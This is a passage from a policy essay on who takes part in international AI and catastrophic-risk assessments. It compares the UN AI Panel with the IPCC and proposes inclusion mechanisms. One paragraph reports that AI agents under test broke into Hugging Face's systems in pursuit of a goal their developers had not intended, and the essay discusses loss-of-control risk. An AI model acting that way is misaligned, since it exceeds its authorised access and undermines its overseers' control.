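The IPCC's plenary, which approves each summary line by line, gives governments far more power than either side proposed for the AI panel. The AI panel has no plenary. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution, which left the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to both write and apply the panel's rules. The co-chairs also brief the General Assembly as part of what a UN transcript of one such meeting describes as an "interactive dialogue" that can be held up to twice a year. Delegates can join the discussion, but the UN AI Panel states that the UN does not review or approve its findings.

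Developing countries had good reasons to want a stronger link. A ministry that helped choose an assessment's questions is more likely to use the answers. A plenary also lets governments refuse a text they find unjust, as they did in 1995 over the IPCC's valuation of lives in poor countries. If the AI panel made a similar mistake, a government could complain but could not delay the report.

The richer countries could cite the same plenary as a warning, because delegates can remove inconvenient findings as well as insults. Governments that nominate experts may also prefer those who agree with them. Oweke notes that approving the IPCC's reports has become harder as climate change has become more political. On balance, the AI panel's design seems better suited to a subject that changes every few months, but it puts a heavy burden on forty people who meet mostly online and most of whom, in Oweke's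 view, don't know how the UN works.

So far the design has allowed the panel to work quickly. It published its first report, of about sixty pages, less than four months after its first meeting. Ho and colleagues had feared that broad representation would make agreement harder, and Pouget and colleagues had expected a more inclusive assessment to be slower. This report is weak evidence against both predictions because it was preliminary, and the panel does not plan to publish a comprehensive one until 2027.

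The argument about the UN's role returned in November 2026, when a General Assembly committee voted on a draft resolution on AI governance. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that 79 countries voted for it, 57 voted against and 47 abstained, after objections from the United States and the European Union. Russia had proposed the draft to support the panel and the Global Dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The Assembly had created the panel without a vote fifteen months earlier. But the 57 countries did not necessarily oppose the panel, since some may have disliked the draft's wording or the fact that Russia proposed it.

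### Did the members change the report?

The UN AI Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five months after the Safety Report. The table compares how the two reports treat four subjects.

| Subject | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN AI Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | The main focus, with separate sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control | A prominent warning, with short discussions in several places |
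| Languages | No section of its own | One of the report's main findings |
| Inequality | A section on jobs, and figures on uneven use of AI | A theme in most of the report, including who gains from AI and who is harmed |
| Countries' capacity | A section on making society more resilient | A main finding about which countries can influence how AI develops |

The reports differ more in how much space they give catastrophic risk than in what they conclude about it. Bengio and colleagues spend eight pages on loss of control and seven on biological and chemical weapons. The UN panel's chapter on security is three pages long and also covers the environment. But the panel warns in its executive summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It adds that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous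 systems.

The differences are larger on the other subjects. The UN AI Panel notes that people speak more than 7,000 languages, but AI developers build and test for only a small fraction of them. It cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages already have the social and digital foundations for meaningful inclusion. Its examples include health workers in Rwanda who use an AI tool to translate to and from Kinyarwanda.

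The panel also describes a bias in economic research on AI, most of which covers rich countries, large companies and formal jobs. It warns that policies based on this research may not work in the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. Bengio and colleagues report that in some countries more than half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 per cent.

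The UN panel cites a finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The panel suggests that groups of countries may have to pool their data, money, computing power and skilled people.

There is some evidence that members from Africa, Asia and Latin America put these subjects in the report. In April, Mennatallah El-Assady, the Egyptian member, told UN News (2026) that AI models needed to include more cultures and languages, and three months later the panel made the same point. But many researchers from rich countries would have made this point too, so the panel might have made it without those members.

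The two groups also had different instructions. The General Assembly asked the UN panel to cover opportunities and impacts as well as risks. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the Safety Report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN panel's work. They dropped subjects that their 2025 edition had included, such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. That edition suggests that scope matters a great deal, because it was produced outside the UN and still covered these wider harms when its organisers wanted it to.

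Timing also makes the comparison harder. The Safety Report came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which the UN panel discusses at length. Any group writing in June would have said more about cyberattacks than one that had finished in January.

Some people worked on both reports. Besides Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany and Teresa Ludermir of Brazil were senior advisers to the Safety Report and are members of the UN panel. Balaraman Ravindran, another member, was India's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel. Both reports also use the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the problem of when to act on incomplete evidence. Two groups might have reached the same view independently, or Bengio might equally have brought the idea from one to the other.

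Readers can trace a few passages to individual members. The UN report explains the difference between fluent and factual text with a diagram adapted from an article that Schölkopf co-wrote. He clearly influenced the report, but he is a German scientist who would have been a natural choice for a much narrower panel. To find out what the other members added, researchers would need the drafts, the comments and a record of who proposed each passage.

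The mandate probably explains most of the difference in which subjects the reports cover. Regional members are more likely to have influenced the choice of examples and how much attention the panel gave to gaps in the evidence. The comparison weakens the fear that a broad panel would let present harms push catastrophic risk out of its report. That might still have happened under a chair other than Bengio, who has warned about such risks for years.

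### Reactions in July

The panel presented its findings at the first substantive session of the Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) described the session as a discussion between governments, technology companies, academics and civil society. More than thirty of the panel's forty members planned to attend, according to a UN AI Panel press release (2026), so delegates had a chance to question them in person. Climate assessors have found such contact at least as influential as the printed report.

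The officials quoted in the release stressed different parts of the report. Guterres said the risks were real and waiting was becoming more harmful. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, focused on inequality, saying AI's benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data.

Supporters saw the panel's breadth as valuable in itself. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* contrasted the panel with that summer's G7 summit, where heads of state met with technology company chief executives while the rest of the world watched. This argument is about fairness, so it would hold even if every member had written exactly what an American would have.

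On 8 July, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected that the panel's preliminary report gave too much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and too little to the harm that existing systems already do. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that these priorities matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They did not question those members' integrity, but they wanted the panel to explain how it had ranked its topics.

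Catastrophic risk dominates the panel's public warnings, but it takes up much less of the report than health, work, education and human rights. The panel could still have avoided much of the criticism by publishing its reasons for choosing these topics.

This disagreement did not divide people by region. The critics who wanted less emphasis on catastrophe worked in Sweden. Ressa, who has spent most of her career in the Philippines, said in the UN AI Panel's press release that the risks to "our species" were too high. An organiser who appointed people from the Global South expecting them to raise only present harms would have misjudged her.

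Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* criticised the definition of AI in the UN AI Panel's report, which describes systems that learn from "experience" and leaves out the people who build them. The criticism is fair of the definition but less fair of the report as a whole. Elsewhere in the report, the Panel states that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and describes AI's power to persuade people as "engineered, not inevitable".

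Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* raised a third objection, that a global fund for AI would not free poorer countries from dependence on foreign companies. A country could pay for its own data centres and still rely on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. This is a weakness in plans to close the gap with money alone, but the panel had said only that such a fund, which Guterres had proposed, "may help".

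### Employers and donors

Everyone who negotiated the panel's design wanted it to be independent of big technology companies, yet Oweke counted four members whose main jobs were at American ones. He also noted that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Four of the forty members can't outvote the rest, but they may have disproportionate influence when the panel discusses technical matters that few others have seen first-hand.

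A panel member can hold a regional seat and also have a tie to a company. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, the Ethiopian member, leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, and the panel has to assess Microsoft's products. In Global Issues' *Africa needs its own AI solutions, not borrowed ones, says expert* (2026), he urged African countries to identify their own problems before choosing a technology, instead of copying other regions. He probably knows more than most academics about using AI in East Africa, so a panel that excluded everyone in his position could lose some of the regional experts it most wanted to include.

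Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, but Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had not published their declarations. The report names its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with money from the technology industry, but does not give the amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence that donors had captured the panel, but found it awkward that a body warning about the power of a few rich countries and firms depended on such donors.

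The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its own confidential and has a committee review them. The AI panel is therefore no more secretive than the IPCC about individual declarations, but it has a stronger reason to publish them because so much AI research depends on industry money.

Tucker and colleagues were also unsure whether governments could filter the panel's findings. The panel's *FAQ* rules out UN approval but does not explain how members settle disagreements. In the report, the members claim a "broad consensus" and add that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues misquote this as saying that no member endorses every point. Their complaint is still reasonable, because the General Assembly set up the panel partly to document disagreements, and the disclaimer doesn't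 show who disagreed or about what.

The criticism became more specific in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The article was headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*.

The UN's acknowledgement supports the case for publishing every member's declaration, but it is not evidence that money changed any of the panel's findings. Four days before the article appeared, the panel published a severe account of a failure at OpenAI, which a group protecting that company would be unlikely to do. Donors could still affect an assessment in less visible ways, such as by influencing which subjects it leaves out.

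### The briefs on control and capacity

That account was the panel's first thematic brief. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the UN AI Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that the three conditions researchers had long warned about were all present: a goal the developers had not intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

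The second brief, published in November 2026, was about how countries can build their own ability to use AI. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel said a country can use existing AI systems, adapt models that anyone can download, or build its own. A government that wanted a language model for its own people could take an open model, rent computing power, and train the model further on carefully chosen local data at modest cost. The panel thought data had the highest reuse value of these investments but attracted the least money.

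Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, gives some of the figures behind the brief. About two billion people were still offline in 2026. Between April and June, 28.8 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2 per cent in the Global South. Among the mostly rich members of the OECD, 83 per cent had bodies responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but only 39 per cent required a risk assessment before an agency used a system.

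The panel again warned about AI's weak performance and safeguards in underrepresented languages, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Tests developed with native speakers would help a health ministry, for instance, check a model in its patients' languages before using it. Such advice is probably more useful to most governments than another estimate of when AI might escape human control, and a panel of frontier AI specialists would have been less likely to give it.

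The panel published the brief just before a summit on AI safety in Barbados, which may explain why it linked capacity to risk. According to Xinhua, the panel believes countries can "sidestep many AI risks" by building narrower systems and adapting open models, as long as frontier models have effective safeguards. This is good advice for some risks. For example, a hospital that uses a program designed only to read X-rays avoids many of the errors a general chatbot might make. But a country can't avoid an engineered epidemic or an attack on the world's banks by choosing its own software carefully, because the system that causes the harm may be running in another country.

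## Which inclusion mechanisms still make sense?

The UN AI Panel kept some of the IPCC's inclusion mechanisms, the rules and resources meant to widen who takes part in an assessment. It has regional balance and two co-chairs from different parts of the world, for example, but governments do not approve its findings. Anyone who sets up a panel on another catastrophic risk will face the same choices, and can learn from the people who have just made them for drug-resistant infections.

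### Borrowing from the IPCC for drug resistance

Antimicrobial resistance occurs when bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites stop responding to medicines that once worked against them. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), a news report, researchers associated 4.71 million deaths in 2021 with bacterial resistance, and the heaviest burden falls on low- and middle-income countries. In 2024 the UN's members asked for an independent scientific panel on the subject. Four international agencies launched it in Abuja on 7 December 2026, about a year later than planned.

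While the agencies were drafting the panel's rules, *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) examined which IPCC practices were worth copying. It drew on Hannah Hughes's many years of research on the IPCC and on interviews and roundtables with people who had worked in it or studied it. Fourteen of the 28 people invited took part, so much of the advice is the opinion of a small, experienced group.

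Hughes and colleagues' main point about poorer countries is that giving them a place at meetings and paying for their travel does not guarantee them influence. When sessions overrun, delegates whose travel the IPCC pays for sometimes have to leave before governments finish approving a summary. For the fourth assessment, only half of developing countries' focal points nominated any authors, compared with more than 90 per cent of those in developed countries. Hughes and colleagues therefore want the new panel to look for experts through scientific networks, charities and international bodies as well as governments.

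They also warn that the choice of parent organisation affects which ministry deals with a panel in each country. An environment ministry or weather service usually handles climate. An AI panel that sent its call for nominations to defence ministries would probably hear from different people than one that wrote to education ministries.

The agencies copied the IPCC selectively. An early draft gave the panel a plenary of governments and experts. By November 2025 the plenary had gone, and a committee of 30 independent experts would make the decisions instead (Global Strategy Lab, 2025). The change made the panel simpler, but South Centre's *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2025), from a think tank of developing countries, pointed out that it would give countries that could afford to send someone more say in what the panel studied. Governments would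 now be observers with no assured money for travel, and the draft allowed remote attendance at only one of the two meetings a year. The South Centre asked for online participation at every meeting and objected to the secretariat picking the first members itself.

At the launch, WHO's chief scientist, Sylvie Briand, announced an open call for the 30 experts and said that governments and others could propose subjects. The members will serve as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest. The secretariat will be in Nairobi. The first meeting should take place in 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the design works.

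Drug resistance resembles climate change more than it resembles the gravest AI risks. Hospitals in many countries already record resistant infections, and little of the evidence is secret. The new panel is therefore a good guide to problems such as travel and nominations, but it has not had to deal with closed models or classified files. Participants in a workshop reported by United Nations University (2025) wanted new panels to learn from existing ones but also to suit their own fields of science.

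### Ten mechanisms

The table gives a verdict on each mechanism for assessments of existential and AI risk.

| Mechanism | Main purpose | What threatens it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum numbers of authors by region | Trust and fairness | Few people outside a handful of countries have examined frontier models closely | Changed: set the minimum for the whole panel, not every chapter |
| Paired co-chairs | Trust and influence | Very little | As it is |
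| Open nomination | A wider search for talent | Governments may treat the subject as a security matter and favour loyal candidates | As it is, as long as people can nominate themselves |
| Paid travel and working time | Influence for members with fewer resources | Companies control the models | Changed: add model access and computing time |
| Training and fellowships | More qualified candidates | Much of the best experience comes from working inside a few companies | Changed: add placements, equipment and jobs at home |
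| Translation | Trust and missing evidence | Very little | As it is |
| Open expert review | Finding mistakes | Some evidence is secret or dangerous | Changed: open review of a public draft, vetted review of a restricted annex |
| Regional chapters | Missing evidence | An unprecedented catastrophe has left no regional records | Changed: organise chapters by vulnerability and response |
| Indigenous and local knowledge | Missing evidence and fairness | No community has experienced the worst hazards | Changed: use it mainly for vulnerability, response and past harm |
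| Government approval of summaries | Governments' acceptance of the findings | Some governments promote the technology or hold the secrets, and AI changes quickly | Fails: let governments help set the questions and comment on drafts |

Translation is the least controversial of these mechanisms. The IPCC pays to translate its summaries into all the UN's official languages, but authors and reviewers work on drafts in English. AI can now produce a rough translation of a long draft in minutes, and a specialist who speaks the language can correct the important passages. Translation should also help assessors use evidence published in other languages. Markham (2024), in *IPCC Must Include More Global South Scientists, Indigenous and Traditional Knowledge Holders*, reports that many delegates at an IPCC meeting wanted its authors to make better use of such sources. Markham adds that journals can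 charge researchers thousands of dollars to publish, so some good work from poorer countries never reaches the literature that assessors read.

### Seats and chairs

The IPCC applies its minimum for developing-country authors to every chapter. An AI panel that did the same could struggle to find enough authors for its most technical chapters. A chapter on interpreting a model's internal activity, for example, might need five authors, two of them from developing countries. There are some qualified people, but not many, and several panels may want them at once. A minimum for the whole panel gives the organisers more freedom to match people to subjects.

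But organisers could easily abuse this freedom by putting Americans and Europeans in charge of assessing the hazard and leaving everyone else to write about its effects on society. In a presentation about the drug-resistance panel, Poirier (2025) listed quotas for the governing body, the expert panel and the working groups. Such quotas would make this division harder.

A reasonable compromise would be to reserve a place in each technical chapter for a qualified author who works outside the countries where the leading developers are based. Someone working in Norway could fill it as well as someone working in Kenya, because the purpose is to include an author who depends less on those companies and their governments. If only some members see secret evidence, that smaller group needs its own minimum for regional representation. Otherwise, a balanced panel could leave its most important judgements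 to a few people from one country.

Pairing a chair from a richer country with one from a poorer country is easier to defend. Chairs have to run meetings, settle arguments and notice who has not spoken, and they can do this without having trained a frontier model. At the IPCC, however, nearly all the support staff worked at the richer country's institution, and Hughes and colleagues say that institution's scientific outlook and contacts came to dominate the reports as a result. A single support office that answers to both chairs would be fairer.

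### Chapters on vulnerability and response

A chapter called "Human extinction in Africa" would have no regional records to draw on, unlike an IPCC chapter on African droughts. It would make more sense to group places by what makes them vulnerable and how they could respond.

An assessment of nuclear war could have a chapter on countries that import most of their grain, bringing together experts from Egypt and Japan. Another chapter could cover countries that normally export food and would have to decide whether to keep selling it. An AI assessment could compare countries where most people keep their money on their phones, or power grids that staff can still run by hand. Authors would be included because they have knowledge the panel needs.

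Ministers like to see their own region in the table of contents, and some may ignore a report without a chapter on it. The panel could instead give them a short summary for each region, drawn from all the chapters. This would take some extra work, but much less than writing five regional chapters that repeat the same physics or computer science.

People disagree more about Indigenous and local knowledge. *Engaging meaningfully with Indigenous Knowledges to transform IPCC assessments*, a briefing from the London research institute IIED, draws on interviews with nine experienced authors. It argues that Indigenous knowledge has its own methods and standards, and that assessors should not wait for Western scientists to validate it. The seventh IPCC assessment is the first with Indigenous lead authors in all three working groups. But the IPCC acknowledges in a workshop report (IPCC, 2026) that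 its approach has been less systematic than that of IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity. IPBES has a permanent task force on Indigenous and local knowledge and holds formal dialogues while its authors are still drafting.

Local knowledge can matter a great deal in responding to superintelligent machines or artificial viruses, even though no community has generations of experience with them. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, many people caught the virus at funerals where mourners washed the body. A virologist could have identified this danger, but official burial teams met resistance until they worked with families and religious leaders on safer rites that people would accept.

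The panel should decide how much to check a claim based on what kind of claim it is. If elders describe how their community isolated itself during an earlier epidemic, the panel can accept their account as evidence of what happened there. It would need more evidence to conclude that the same approach would stop a new virus in a large city.

Secrecy may even make it easier to respect Indigenous Peoples' right to decide who may use their knowledge. According to IIED, the IPCC and IPBES are committed to open data, which often conflicts with that right. A panel that already has a way to restrict dangerous evidence could also use it for knowledge that a community wants to share only with certain authors.

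### Access to models as well as meetings

Travel funding lets an author from Nairobi attend a meeting, but it does not let them test the AI model discussed there. AI panels should therefore treat access to models and computers as a basic cost of participation, like travel.

The IPCC offers a precedent for giving authors free access to journals. According to Hughes and colleagues, the support unit for the physical-science working group persuaded several publishers to give its authors free access during the fourth assessment. The IPCC meant to extend this access to all three groups, but in the fifth assessment the group on limiting climate change could only offer a database and encourage authors to share papers. An agreement covering every author from the start would have avoided this problem.

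An AI panel's support office could negotiate an agreement with each developer in the same way. The agreement should give all the technical authors the same access and prohibit the developer from changing the model during a test or closing an account because it dislikes the results. The office could also rent computers on which authors can study open-weight models.

Access to models is probably a bigger obstacle than money. The IPCC pays about 4,000 Swiss francs for a journey, which would buy roughly 100 million tokens from Mythos 5.2 at its list price, enough for a hundred fairly large tests. But only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can buy these tokens. If a developer refused access, the panel would have to say so in its report and rely on published tests and on models that anyone can download.

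Authors also need paid time. Hughes and colleagues found that senior IPCC authors in developed countries often get research support from their governments or employers, while those elsewhere often do not. Some drop out as the work mounts, but their names stay on the chapter. A panel could pay an author's employer for one day a week of the author's time, so that a university in Lusaka, for example, could hire someone to cover their classes.

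### Does regional training work?

Better access helps only people who know how to use it. The IPCC used the money from its 2007 Nobel Peace Prize to fund scholarships for climate scientists from developing countries. Several smaller programmes now train AI safety researchers outside the usual centres.

A fellowship in Cape Town on cooperative AI brought together a local AI safety group, the University of Cape Town and two foreign organisations. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with people and with one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* notes that Lambda, a cloud-computing company, provided the computing time. According to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a fundraising appeal, each place costs about $20,500, nearly half of which is the fellow's stipend.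 The organisers had money for six fellows and room for up to nine more. They hoped to attract researchers whom strict visa rules keep out of programmes elsewhere.

Other programmes are much cheaper. In 2026 Apart Research and its regional partners ran a weekend AI safety hackathon across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* puts the cost of the Colombian event at about $3,430, or $104 for each person who attended. AI Safety México ran two sites, in Mérida and Guadalajara, to reach people a single-city event would have left out. A place on the Cape Town fellowship costs almost 200 times as much as one in Bogotá, but fellows do supervised research, while a weekend event can only introduce people to the subject.

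The best of the few measured results come from Condor Camp, which held a course for 24 people in South Africa in November 2024. According to a comment on Manifund, a third of the participants later applied for entry-level positions, including a fellowship at Anthropic. All the applicants passed the first screening, and 8 per cent of the participants, or about two people, got further. The same share took part in evaluations for Britain's AI Security Institute. Participants also founded AI safety groups at the universities of Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch.

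These are encouraging results for a small course, but there was no comparison group. People who apply for an AI safety camp are already interested in the subject, and some would probably have entered the field without it. The University of Cape Town's *Impact & Outcomes* lists more than 20 trained researchers from at least seven countries and influence on policy in two, but it doesn't make clear how much of this has happened and how much is a goal. Abba Muhammad Gadanya, who leads a governance programme that produced 55 graduates from across Africa, set a harder test. According to allAfrica, he said in a closing message at the graduation that the real measure would be decisions in ministries, universities and regulators, not certificates.

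Training also achieves little if there are no jobs afterwards. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* describes how organisers built a route into the field there, but its two best-known programmes later closed: the original, Brazilian-founded Condor Camp and a fellowship at a university in Mexico City. Their graduates may move to London or San Francisco, or take up other work. A panel that wants African or Latin American authors in ten years would do better to help pay for a few permanent research posts than to sponsor a new course every year.

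Who funds these programmes also matters. The Cape Town fellowship's backers include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which belongs to the same small circle of donors that Cremer and Kemp criticised. Its fellows may absorb the field's usual assumptions along with valuable skills. If every new researcher learns to think about the danger the same way, a panel can recruit from more countries without gaining much variety in its judgement. Local universities should therefore have a large say in what the programmes teach.

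### Who approves the summary?

Line-by-line approval is the IPCC mechanism that transfers worst, although governments that have argued over a text do find it harder to disown later. Governments do not use their approval power equally. Hughes and colleagues report that roughly 120 of the IPCC's 195 member governments attend its plenary sessions, but only about 40 take an active part in the decisions. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia are among the most active, so approval does give some developing countries influence. It gives much less to a small country with one delegate, especially if that delegate has to leave before the session ends.

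The difficulties would be greater for AI. Pouget and colleagues consider its effects harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more caught up in national rivalries. The United States voted against appointing the members of the UN AI Panel. If the panel needed consensus, American and Chinese delegates could each block any sentence about their own country's companies. Even a compromise might take so long to reach that the text would describe outdated models.

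Some participants in discussions organised by Hughes and colleagues thought it would be enough for governments to approve a report's outline and comment on its draft, with the authors deciding the final text. This seems the best replacement. Officials would still help choose the questions, and they learn a good deal from reviewing drafts. Approving the outline could require a large majority instead of unanimity, so that no single government could keep its own industry out of the report. A government that disagreed with the final text could publish a signed objection, and the authors would have to reply.

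Governments would lose the power that let them stop an offensive passage in 1995, and they would find it easier to ignore the report. Both drawbacks are probably acceptable for a subject in which some of the most powerful governments have so much at stake.

### An invented example: thirty people and an engineered pandemic

Suppose the UN General Assembly asks for a two-year assessment of pandemics that someone might cause with an engineered virus or bacterium. Everything here except the IPCC's travel costs is invented, including the numbers. The panel has 30 members, the same number as the new committee on drug resistance.

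Anyone can apply to join the panel, and governments, universities and charities can nominate people. National academies in different regions choose a selection committee of seven scientists, which first lists the skills the panel needs. It then fills the places so that at least four members work in each of the UN's five regional groups and no more than three work in any one country. The committee counts people by workplace because it wants members who know how local hospitals and laboratories operate. One of the two chairs comes from a richer country and the other from a poorer one, and they share one support office.

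| Part of the report | Who writes it | Who sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What someone could make, and how AI might help | 8 specialists in viruses, bacteria, laboratory safety and AI tools for biology | Everyone sees the chapter. Six vetted members see the restricted annex |
| Who would be most vulnerable | 8 specialists in epidemics, hospitals, population and animal health | Everyone |
| How people could respond | 10 specialists in vaccines, supplies, public health, economics and community relations | Everyone |
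| How likely it is, and how sure the panel is | 4 specialists in forecasting, risk analysis, law and ethics | Everyone sees the estimates. The annex supports some of them |

The chapter on vulnerability compares places where a laboratory takes more than a week to identify an unfamiliar infection, cities that depend on imported oxygen, and islands that could close their ports, instead of having sections on Africa or Europe. Authors from Fiji and Iceland might work together on the islands. The chapter on response uses evidence from earlier epidemics, and local health workers and Indigenous organisations are invited to comment on its outline before anyone starts writing.

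The six vetted members include three from the first team and one from each of the others. Between them, they must work in at least four regions. They read dangerous material in a secure room and cannot take copies. If each reader had a 1 per cent chance of disclosing it, the risk of a leak would be about 6 per cent with six readers and 26 per cent with all 30. Adding four outside reviewers for the annex would raise the risk from 6 to about 10 per cent. The panel accepts this because six people who have worked closely together may all make the same mistake.

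Everyone else can review the public draft. The panel follows the IPCC, which let any expert register to comment on the first draft of its new physical-science volume between 10 August and 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026). Unlike the IPCC, the panel has the vetted group check comments before publishing them, because a well-meaning reviewer might describe a dangerous method while pointing out a gap. The group decides by majority what to withhold. A single member can ask for a second look but cannot release or suppress anything.

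The public report might say that an AI tool gave substantial help with one step in most of the tests, while the annex would name the step and the tool. The public report would also include the estimates each member made before the discussions, any signed dissents, everyone's financial interests, and a list of the conclusions that depend on the annex.

If a government says it has intelligence about a secret weapons programme but will show it only to its own citizens, the panel reports this as the government's claim, separately from the panel's own findings.

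Under this design, the vetted members could gain too much authority over the other 24, and the security check could exclude good candidates from poorer countries unless they could appeal. A company could also refuse to let the panel test its model, however the seats are arranged.

### What inclusion costs

Paying for members' time would cost more than flying them to meetings. If each of the 30 members worked one day a week, 48 weeks a year, for two years, their 2,880 days would cost about 1.15 million Swiss francs at 400 francs a day. Flying them all to four meetings, at the IPCC's price of 4,000 francs a journey, would cost 480,000. Eight support staff at 120,000 francs a year would add 1.92 million over the two years, for a total of about 3.55 million before translation, computers or the secure room.

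The European Commission has pledged €2.5 million over three years to the drug-resistance panel (The Brussels Times, *EU pledges €2.5m to global fight against deadly drug-resistant infections*, 2026). That would not cover the cost of the invented panel. The cost is small compared with that of a pandemic, but the IPCC's shrinking fund shows the risk of relying on yearly donations. Donors could pay for the whole assessment before it begins, so that members from poorer countries would not be the first to suffer from a cut.

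Wider participation also takes time. A review period of nearly eight weeks is tolerable for climate science, but an AI company can release a new model before it ends. Amuasi (2025), in *Designing an AMR Scientific Panel*, considers the IPCC's reporting too slow even for drug resistance and recommends "living" reviews, which authors update as evidence arrives. An AI panel could publish short briefs after a ten-day review and keep the longer review for its main report. Reviewers who work in a second language or have heavy teaching duties would find ten days difficult, so faster reports would lose some of the people open review is meant to attract.

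Tokenism costs less money but can do more damage. IIED found that when Indigenous contributors joined late, their participation was often tokenistic because others had already decided what the chapter would cover. A panel can reduce this risk by appointing everyone before it agrees on the outline. It can also record who drafted each section and remove the names of people who did no work. If the record shows that members from Africa wrote only the boxes and case studies, readers will know that the panel was less inclusive than it looked from its list of members.

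The least visible drawback is that the panel takes specialists' time away from the countries it wants to include. If a country has ten specialists in dangerous viruses and one of them gives the panel a day a week, it loses 2 per cent of its specialist time, compared with 0.01 per cent for a country with 2,000 such specialists. The specialist might otherwise have spent that day training a student or investigating an outbreak.

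The same few people also receive many of the invitations. Balaraman Ravindran, who has served on the UN AI Panel and the Safety Report's advisory panel, leads a centre in Madras that helped to found the new network for testing AI in the Global South. According to Digital Watch, he pointed out at the network's launch that several AI safety networks were starting at the same time, and asked them to coordinate. Panels could share their reviews of the evidence, hold meetings in the same week and city, and agree not to recruit anyone who already serves on two others. They would then have to look harder for less famous experts, who may have more time and may know more about the problem.
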